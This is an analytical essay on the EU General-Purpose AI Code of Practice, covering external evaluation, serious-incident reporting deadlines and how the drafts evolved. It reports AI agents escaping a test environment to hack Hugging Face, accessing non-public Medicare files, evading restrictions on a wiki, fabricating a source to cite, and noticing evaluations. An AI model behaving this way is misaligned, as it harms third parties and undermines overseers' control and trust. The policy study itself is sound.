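In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters summarize the feedback they received on outside evaluation. Providers objected that there were still few evaluators, that outside tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could turn into a requirement for official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters responded by limiting the duty to particular cases. They also clarified that companies could disagree with an evaluator's recommendations and didn't have to submit the results before release.

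This didn't satisfy CCIA Europe (2024), a lobby group for technology companies, which complained that the draft had revived mandatory third-party assessment after the EU's legislators had explicitly rejected it. Companies also argued that the Act allows either internal or external testing, so the Code should treat outside testing as voluntary. This objection is serious because the Code can't add duties to the Act. But the Act requires providers to evaluate their models and assess their risks, and a voluntary code can reasonably specify outside testing as one way to do so.

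The next draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), made outside testing the default but included several concessions. Because stakeholders still thought there were too few evaluators, the duty would start only on 2 November 2025. Companies could refuse evaluators who wouldn't protect trade secrets. Some stakeholders had disliked the mention of the AI Office as a possible evaluator, so the drafters explained that companies could choose their own. After complaints about "non-restrictive access" to released models, the drafters accepted access through an online interface.

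Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA still objected to "burdensome external risk assessments". Digital Watch's *EU draft AI code faces industry pushback* describes similar complaints from DOT Europe, another industry group, about testing before and after release. The think tank interface defended mandatory testing before release, which it called arguably the most contentious measure in the process. In a letter described in CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, a coalition asked for mandatory third-party testing and warned that several large providers had cut back on safety testing while their models became more capable.

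The final text kept outside testing as the default and dropped the November start date. It also let companies delay publication longer, allowed minor increases in capability and introduced the "fail to appoint" wording. Under the second draft, evaluators testing a model before release could report their results independently and were guaranteed protection from retaliation. Appendix 3.5 contains neither provision.

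This history supports the claim that appointed experts can write a specific practice despite companies' objections, although the companies won exceptions and softer wording. It's hard to be sure which companies secured which change, since the drafters usually attributed feedback only to "stakeholders" or "providers".

### Outside evaluations in practice

Leading companies were using outside evaluators before the Code applied to them, so their use of evaluators now is not strong evidence that the Code works. The terms they offer evaluators are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight companies and set the Code's requirements on access and evaluators' qualifications alongside models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

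METR, a non-profit that measures how well models perform long tasks, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. The arrangement probably gave METR better evidence, but readers have to trust that the review removed only sensitive information. Appendix 3.5 doesn't rule out an approval requirement like this, although an evaluator must reach its conclusions free from the company's control.

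According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's capabilities and tests, Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January 2026. Anthropic released the model 12 days later, on 5 February. Apollo, which tests models for deception, found that the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. It had less than half of the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. This doesn't show a breach, because the period is only an example and Anthropic could rely on other evaluators. But counting the evaluators without reading the report would lead someone to overestimate how much scrutiny the model received.

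Some evaluators are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. Because it doesn't depend on developers' fees, it should meet the Code's definition of independence more easily than a commercial testing firm.

### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

An evaluation examines what a model can do, while an audit examines whether a company followed its own rules. An evaluator might find that a model can break into a simulated network. An auditor would check whether the company ran the cyber tests it had promised, showed the results to the right managers, and applied the safeguards in its framework. A company can therefore pass an audit even if its model is dangerous, or fail one even if its model is harmless.

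The Code requires outside evaluation of models, with the exceptions above, but requires outside checks on the company's risk management only "as appropriate". The second draft listed a positive verdict from an external auditor as a possible performance indicator, but the drafters later dropped all such indicators.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit could reveal that a company had repeatedly cut its evaluators' time, which a report on a single model might not show. But annual audits would be a poor substitute for testing before release, because a company can release several models between audits.

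Evaluators who work inside a company might do some of both jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and notice a problem months before an outsider who receives a nearly finished version. But they would depend on the company for access to its staff and systems, and they might hesitate to criticise people they work with every day. They also wouldn't automatically satisfy Appendix 3.5, because they would fail the Code's definition of independence if the company directed their work or provided most of their income.

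## Which incidents must companies report, and how fast?

Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter requires signatories to track *serious incidents* involving their models and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Its reporting deadlines are among the firmest numerical requirements in the chapter. The general ISO standards on risk have no such deadlines.

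### Four deadlines

In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, Measure 9.3 bases the deadline for an initial report on the kind of harm.

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
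| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The model's contribution may be indirect, and the company doesn't have to be certain of it. A suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough.

A company has twice as long to report a death as a network intrusion, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. They probably reflect urgency. An intruder may still be inside the network, and other potential victims can protect themselves if they hear quickly, whereas it may take some time to work out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's suicide.

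The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. If a company files its initial report on 1 March and resolves the incident on 10 April, it must send an update by 29 March and the final report by 9 June. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company makes that judgement first, but it would gain little by keeping an incident open because it would have to keep sending updates.

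### What a report contains, and who reads it

To the best of the company's knowledge, the initial report must include:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model, and any available material that describes its role;
- what the company has done or intends to do in response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

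The company can leave two further items for later reports. One is a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern the company noticed while monitoring the model after release. If the company lacks any required information, it must record the gap. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains this as a duty to report what the company knows, and points to a template for doing so.

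These reports go to authorities, and the AI Office treats them as confidential, so journalists and researchers can't check whether a company met its deadline. Commitment 9 also doesn't require companies to inform the public or the victims. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google has signed the Code, but its public silence didn't breach Commitment 9.

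### What counts as serious

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (as quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised them.

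The Commission's draft guidance on incidents suggests how serious an incident might have to be before companies must report it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a disruption of infrastructure is serious if it creates an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. It is irreversible if, for instance, the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure or can't restore essential data. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale.

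Suppose someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's patient records system for three days. The disruption is serious if it endangers patients' lives, but it probably isn't irreversible if the hospital then restores everything from a backup. The two-day deadline would not apply, though the five-day deadline for cyberattacks might. The Commission wrote this guidance for high-risk AI systems, so it applies to general-purpose models only by analogy.

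The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has a legal weakness. A breach is the only event in Measure 9.3 with no counterpart among the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails wherever the Act defines a term. A company could therefore argue that a breach is a serious incident only if it also kills someone, damages property or causes another of the listed harms.

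The AI Office can fairly reply that, under Commission guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta point out that those guidelines aren't binding, but signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance and with its purpose of reducing systemic risk. This makes the reply stronger against a signatory than against a company that never signed.

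#### Near misses and small incidents

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. If a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the company doesn't have to file an initial report. However, Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses can require a company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report. The AI Office may therefore learn about a near miss eventually, but the company doesn't have to report it within a few days.

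Hennis, a consultant, was writing about DseWiki, a German collaborative site for developers. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the site to leave results and hints for one another. Investigators counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

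OpenAI filed an incident report, and the Commission declined to say when the report arrived. Hennis couldn't find a clear basis for it in the Act, because nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, likewise wrote that the Code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event. OpenAI may have preferred to report when in doubt. The Code makes that easier by stating in a recital that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

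But a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. So a company can report one doubtful case, leave out another, and defend both decisions.

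The wiki also fits an earlier criticism. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected that the Commission's draft guidance assumed that one system would cause one harmful event (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*). Harm can also build up from many interactions, none of which looks serious alone. The Code lets a company combine several similar serious incidents in one report, but it has no rule for when many minor events add up to a serious one.

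### When the company becomes aware

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the incident. This is sensible, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. But it also gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one that watches its models closely.

Measure 9.1 is supposed to prevent companies from benefiting in this way. They must review sources such as police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to tell them about problems. The five-day deadline depends on this process requirement, because the AI Office has to judge how good a company's monitoring was to decide whether the company should have known earlier.

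The Code also doesn't state explicitly whose knowledge starts the reporting period. An engineer might recognise traces of a model in an attack on Monday, the security team might confirm them on Thursday, and the executives might hear a week later. The reference to reasonable suspicion favours Monday or Thursday, since a company could otherwise delay the deadline by passing news up slowly.

All four deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the glossary doesn't define. An attack that disables the company's own communications would presumably qualify. Having a large amount of data to search is a weaker excuse, because it may explain why a company took months to discover an incident, but the deadlines don't start until the company discovers it.

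### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had signed the Code. The dates up to 20 July come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident and from press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
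| 11–13 July | The agents intrude into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 25 July | The initial report is due, if OpenAI first became aware on 20 July |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that OpenAI has informed them |
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to investigate and fine providers |

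The deadline of 25 July fell on a Saturday. The Code uses "business days" for some other duties but plain "days" here, so the weekend presumably counts. If OpenAI had already had a reasonable suspicion on 16 July, the report would have been due on 21 July.

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during tests, and OpenAI had disclosed its own incident some days earlier. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission between 20 July and the last days of the month. The officials gave no exact date, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

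It is also unclear whether OpenAI's first notice contained everything an initial report requires. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* described the companies' briefings as voluntary, though that word doesn't appear in the official's quoted remarks. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was still asking both companies in November how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

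Even if the report was late, the Commission had no power to fine OpenAI until 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

#### Did OpenAI owe a report at all?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta find it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident, and note that the attack arguably led to none of the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. They cite Bastians and Herbosch for this reading, even though that article concludes that the incident was reportable.

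The dispute is therefore partly about what harm triggers the duty to report. If a serious cybersecurity breach is enough, as the Code and the Commission's guidelines suggest, OpenAI had to report within five days. If the breach must have caused one of the Act's four results, the best argument that OpenAI had to report is probably that the breach damaged property. That would depend on how much Hugging Face had to repair and on whether compromised computer systems count as damaged property.

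Whether the Act applies may also depend on the model's stage of development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

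Four EU lawmakers, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have also argued that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected this in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the internal market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as an open question in the Commission's inquiry.

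The Code's wording supports the Commission's position. Commitment 9 covers the "entire model lifecycle", which a recital defines to include development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so a company that disputed the point in court might still win.

Under the Commission's interpretation, the duty to report depends partly on where an escaped model goes. If the same model had broken into a company with no European users or customers, OpenAI could have argued that the EU market was unaffected, even though the loss of control would have been just as worrying. An escape in which the model only read some web pages might likewise count only as a near miss, although the model had got past the same safeguards.

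### The Australian Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August, during a retrospective review prompted by the Hugging Face case. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and how OpenAI gave notice.

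OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the review had covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. That could explain the wait from June to August, but not why OpenAI took until September to pass on what it had found. Lehane acknowledged that the company should have been much faster.

No AI-specific rule clearly set a deadline for telling Australia. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and national authorities under the AI Act, not to a foreign government whose portal a model has entered. OpenAI may not have had to report to the AI Office either, since an intrusion into an Australian website doesn't obviously affect the EU market. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. OpenAI and the Australian government are now working on recommendations for formal reporting protocols.

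American state laws do set deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 set the deadline at 72 hours. The table applies these deadlines to the Medicare case, as if each rule had covered it, to show how much difference they could make. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month, which suggests that it discovered the breach around 10 August, but the table also allows for discovery on 31 August.

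| Rule | Time allowed | Due if found on 10 August | Due if found on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code, for a cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 August | 5 September |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 25 August | 15 September |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 13 August | 3 September |

OpenAI's notice of 10 September would have met only California's deadline, and only if the company had discovered the incident in the last days of August.

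The state laws probably wouldn't have applied, because their triggers are narrower than the Code's. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests meant to provoke such behaviour. Fischer and Presta describe the New York and Illinois definitions as essentially the same, and write that no breakout so far has clearly met them. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the Code's five days, but a company could have a long series of break-ins without having to report any of them.

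### OpenAI's disclosure policy, and Singapore's request

OpenAI announced its own, much broader policy on 16 September 2026, six days after it notified Australia. It promised to disclose unauthorised actions by its models, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, among other problems. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the policy covers every stage from development to deployment, and an incident doesn't have to harm anyone or form part of a pattern to qualify. The policy would cover the wiki, the Medicare portal and many near misses, whether or not they had any connection with Europe.

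OpenAI published six reports on the same day. In one case from May, a model that was asked a question during development created its own source on the internet and then cited it. None of the six incidents had significant consequences, so the Code and the state laws probably would not have required reports. The reports still help outsiders learn how models misbehave before someone gets hurt. But the policy is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which events it covers.

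OpenAI has been less definite about how quickly it will report incidents. On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once it was confident an incident had occurred. He didn't commit to a timeline, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore's government would set one.

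"Once confident" could mean a delay of a day or a month, because the company decides how much investigation it needs. The Code's lower threshold of reasonable suspicion is better for a government that wants to react while an attack is still under way. But authorities will receive some false alarms, and may spend time on incidents that turn out to have nothing to do with a model.

Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to hear about an incident as soon as the company knows. He supported common rules through legislation or regulation and, eventually, international standards, with each government setting its own deadline. The Code's staged reports could satisfy both groups, since the first report can omit the root cause and later ones can add it. In its apology to Australia, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary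 findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

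## How much does the Code leave to the provider?

Broadly, the Code is strict about which risks a signatory must examine and what it must tell the AI Office, and much less strict about how safe the model has to be. For example, a signatory has five days to report a serious cyberattack involving its model, but it decides for itself how much biological risk is acceptable. Most other measures in the Safety and Security Chapter fall between these two in how much they leave to the provider.

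### Nine measures in three classes

A measure is *fixed* if it passes the outsider test, so the AI Office can check compliance without judging whether the company did enough. It is *bounded* if the company has a choice but the text sets a minimum, or a default that the company may depart from only under stated conditions. It is *open* if only words such as "appropriate" define how safe the result has to be.

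Under this rule, examples don't count as a minimum, because a company may ignore them. A duty to explain a choice doesn't make a measure bounded either. Signatories must explain nearly every choice to the AI Office, so counting that duty would leave hardly any measure open. The nine measures below come from the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code.

| Measure | Class | What the text settles | What the company decides |
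|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the four named risks (Appendix 1.4) | Fixed | No signatory may leave one out | How deeply to assess each |
| Supply samples from tests (7.3) | Fixed | At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation | Which evaluations are relevant |
| Deliver the Model Report (7.7) | Fixed | By release, and within five business days of a confirmed update | When an update is ready |
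| Report serious incidents (9.3) | Fixed | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | At first, whether an incident is serious |
| Arrange outside evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Bounded | Required unless one of two exemptions applies | The evaluator, and whether to claim an exemption |
| Set a security goal (6.1) | Bounded | Must cover insiders and a defined outside attacker | Which stronger attackers to expect |
| Apply the security list (6.2, Appendix 4) | Bounded | Use each listed measure or achieve its objective another way | The substitute |
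| Set risk limits in the framework (1.1, 4.1) | Open | The form of the limits | Their level |
| Add safety mitigations (5.1) | Open | They must be "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" | Which ones, and how strong |

Some of these classifications are doubtful. The incident deadlines are fixed only once everyone agrees that an incident is serious, so a stricter reader could call that measure bounded. Frameworks could be classified as less open to the provider's choice. A company can meet the Code's requirements for them and still set a very high limit on risk, but the Code does list what they must contain and requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, which looks like a minimum. The nine rows are also a selection, so they don't show that four-ninths of the Code is fixed.

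The four fixed measures alone would not prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model. It could comply with all of them by examining the required risks, sending its report and samples on time, and reporting every incident by the deadline.

### The process underneath

The Code centres on a cycle that a company must complete before release: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduce them. The company first works out which of five broad types of risk its model might pose: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds the four named risks whatever it has found, and writes scenarios in which each risk could come about. It then analyses each risk by gathering information, testing the model, tracing how the risk could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.

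An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 goes through much the same cycle, so the core of the Code is a process requirement. The Code adds more to that cycle than the ISO standard does. It names four risks, forbids a company to proceed while the company considers a risk unacceptable, and requires the company to give a regulator its reasoning.

On internal governance, the experts appointed to draft the Code came close to adopting the consensus standards that critics contrast with their work. The European Commission's third draft let a company satisfy the measures on internal responsibilities, resources and risk culture by following existing standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Stakeholders had asked which standards they could use to demonstrate compliance. The final text removed this option but kept a detailed allocation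 of responsibilities, under which at least one executive monitors systemic risk without also running research or product development. A recital still says that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where those cover the same ground.

### What the Model Report contains

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report for each model, although one report may cover several closely connected models. It must include:

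- how the company intends the model to behave, with its system prompt and the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
- why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, and how the evaluators ran and scored them;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
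- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The conditions under which a company's safety argument would fail may be the most useful part of the report. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because the model can't operate laboratory equipment. If a later version can do so, the company has to update the report and can't easily claim that the change was irrelevant. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

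Companies normally send the AI Office the report by the day of release. A company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the risk landscape. For a model released on 1 March 2027, the full test results could arrive as late as 22 March, after three weeks of public use. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is similarly safe to a reference model, or will be replaced by a more capable one within a month.

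The five random samples let the AI Office see actual answers as well as scores. It could notice, for instance, that a model scored badly on a biology test because it refused to answer. But five is a small number. If a fraction *p* of the test runs has such a fault, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one faulty run is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one run in ten is faulty, five samples have a 41% chance of including at least one faulty run. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, so the first five are best treated as a spot check.

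### Exact rules for security, loose ones for safeguards

Measure 5.1 sets out the main duty to make the model itself safer in one sentence, followed by eight examples. Safety mitigations must be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against attempts to defeat them and taking account of how the company releases the model. The examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and limiting access to vetted users. A company may use any combination of these or choose other mitigations instead.

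The Code doesn't set a threshold for "sufficiently robust". Suppose testers try 1,000 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, on each of two companies' models, and succeed twice on one and 50 times on the other. Both companies could call their safeguards sufficiently robust if each can fit its result into its own argument that the risk is acceptable.

The security rules are much more exact. Under Measure 6.1, a company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including outside attackers without state backing. The glossary describes these as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. The list must also include insiders, which can be disgruntled employees, industrial spies, or an AI model that tries to copy its own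 weights to another machine. A company must add foreign intelligence services if it expects them to attack, but the company decides whether to expect this.

The goal sets a level of protection for every signatory whose model falls under the security commitment. Of the nine measures in the table, it comes closest to a performance requirement, and as is usual with such requirements, the result is hard to measure.

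Appendix 4 then lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. A company may depart from a listed measure if it achieves the objective in another way and justifies the substitute in its Model Report. For example, the list includes a policy on removable media, to reduce the risk of malware. A company that has physically sealed every USB port has little need for such a policy, and can use the seals as a substitute instead of writing one, without lowering its security.

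The clause is weaker where the objective is vague. Eight of the 25 objectives require only the "reduction" of a risk, with no minimum amount, so even a weak substitute arguably achieves them. Five of the listed measures apply only "as appropriate". The company must still meet its overall security goal, which limits how far it can exploit this wording. It may also phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable.

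The same experts wrote both sets of rules, under the same procedure and with feedback from the same companies, so the procedure can't explain why the security rules are so much more exact. They are probably more exact because companies have protected valuable files for decades, while most safeguards for language models are a few years old and attackers keep finding ways around them. The companies' interests may also have mattered, because strict security protects their own trade secrets and rules on jailbreaks don't.

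### What "appropriate" requires

Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art goes beyond it.

Companies therefore help to define their own duty. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and the chairs assumed between five and fifteen. The glossary doesn't say how many of them have to accept a practice for it to count as best. If all of them must, the least willing provider can block it, as in the example of the five firms and the outside evaluation. Best practice can be much more demanding if a simple majority is enough.

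This definition again relies on the industry's common denominator, though not in exactly the way a committee vote would. Providers have to accept a practice as *best*, but they don't have to be willing to pay for it. Firm A might admit that firm D's €3 million evaluation is the best available and still not want one. On a committee it could simply vote no, but under the glossary its admission would count against it, so its lawyers would presumably advise it not to put the admission in writing.

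The definition also lets the standard rise without anyone amending the Code. Suppose the best filters for dangerous biological requests catch 90% of them, then one company develops a filter that catches 99%. Once the other companies recognise it as the best method, any company still using the old filter would have to explain why the old one was enough. A 90% requirement written into the Code in 2025 would have stayed until the next revision, and the chairs recommended regular reviews only about every two years.

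However, a leader can prevent this by keeping its method secret, since rivals can't accept a practice they don't know about. Providers may also share gaps, such as the lack of clear pausing thresholds that SaferAI often found. A practice that no provider follows is unlikely to count as best practice, so the AI Office would have to rely on other parts of the text to require it.

In the Code, "suitable" refers to a measure's purpose, so a filter that doesn't work isn't appropriate even if every provider uses it. The first recital says that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Prović's description of the Code as requiring state-of-the-art safety mitigations depends on this recital, because Measure 5.1 doesn't use the phrase "state of the art".

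The Code does require model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art". Companies therefore have a stricter explicit standard for measuring risks than for reducing them. The third draft applied the phrase to safety mitigations too, though it defined the state of the art partly by "relevant industry consensus". The final text moved industry agreement from that definition to the definition of best practice, a lower standard, which made "state of the art" more demanding. But it also dropped a provision that let the AI Office list evaluation methods as insufficient.

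The glossary probably makes industry agreement the starting point for deciding what is appropriate, without giving any one company a veto. This should work reasonably well when one developer is visibly ahead of the others, but badly when they all neglect the same thing.

### How the drafts changed

The drafters originally planned a more specific Code. In the European Commission's second draft, each commitment was to have measures, with key performance indicators below them. The chairs called the existing indicators preliminary and expected to include more detailed ones in the final Code, but three months later they had removed all the indicators.

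| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments on systemic risk | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Performance indicators | Preliminary, with more detail expected | None | None |
| Scale for risk tiers | Fixed and comparable across signatories | Each signatory's own | Each signatory's own |
| Security | Specific measures | A common security level, with measures as examples | A goal with minimum attackers, and a list of measures or equivalents |
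| Regular Model Report updates | Every six months, as some stakeholders read the text | None, only after material changes | Every six months for the most capable models |
| Keeping incident records | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

The fall from 19 commitments to 10 exaggerates the change, because the drafters merged many of them.

In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs said they made most of the removals because the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", or meeting the letter of a target while missing its purpose. One indicator for *elicitation*, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, had counted the engineering hours spent on it. A company could log many hours and find nothing, and a small team with a good method might need only a few. The chairs thought this indicator was insufficient and didn't suit the size and structure of many providers.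 Some stakeholders had also read the indicators on internal responsibilities as compulsory, which the chairs hadn't intended.

Gaming is a good reason to drop an indicator based on hours, but a weaker reason to have no indicators at all, because companies can also game a written justification by hiring someone who writes well.

The chairs' summaries partly show who wanted what. Providers in particular complained that regular assessments of their frameworks would create too much paperwork for the safety gained, and preferred assessments after material changes. Unnamed stakeholders found the security measures too prescriptive. The chairs responded by making the third of RAND's five security levels a common goal and turning the measures into examples. Civil society groups and small companies supported keeping a reference to the EU's whistleblower directive. Other stakeholders feared that restating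 the directive's duties would create legal ambiguity, so the drafters moved the reference to a recital.

Losing the common scale for risk tiers probably mattered most. The scale would have let the AI Office see when one company's "high" risk was another's "moderate". The chairs removed it because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently, and they never restored it.

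But the final text reversed some of the weakening in earlier drafts. It brought back regular updates for the most capable models, and it restored a check on whether companies had followed their own frameworks, which the third draft had removed to reduce paperwork. For security, it dropped the reference to RAND's third level as a minimum, but turned the examples back into a list that companies have to follow or replace with something equivalent. The provisions that never returned were mostly yardsticks for comparing companies. The rules about keeping records and delivering documents stayed or became stricter.

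### Did the Code demand anything new?

If companies already did most of what the Code requires, the experts may have been able to write specific practices because nobody had much reason to resist them. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For each measure in the draft's 16 commitments on safety and security, they collected relevant passages from safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

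This suggests that the draft mostly covered subjects on which companies had already made some public statement, but it doesn't show that they already complied. A sentence about testing for cyber risks is relevant to a measure on evaluations, even if the company's tests would fall far short of what the measure requires. A company might also break a promise it has published, or do useful work that it never mentions. Stelling and colleagues say their report is not meant to indicate legal compliance. They also worked from the March draft, so their comparison doesn't cover later changes, such as the new security appendix.

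Five companies out of a dozen is also less than half. If each measure had a precedent at exactly five of twelve companies, the average company would have a precedent for 42% of the measures and would have to start from nothing on the other 58%. The real share with precedents may be higher, because five was a minimum for most measures. Still, a rule made entirely of existing practices can demand a lot from every company it covers. SaferAI's scores are consistent with this, since a combination of the companies' best practices would have scored well above any single company.

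This helps to reconcile the mapping with CSET's view that the chapter went far beyond current practice. CSET also called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it could influence expectations elsewhere as "a minimum standard of practice". Many of the practices were familiar, but a company now had to adopt them together and show the results to a regulator. Companies had for years published model cards and chosen what to put in them, but they had no comparable practice of sending the AI Office an unredacted report with random samples from each relevant test.

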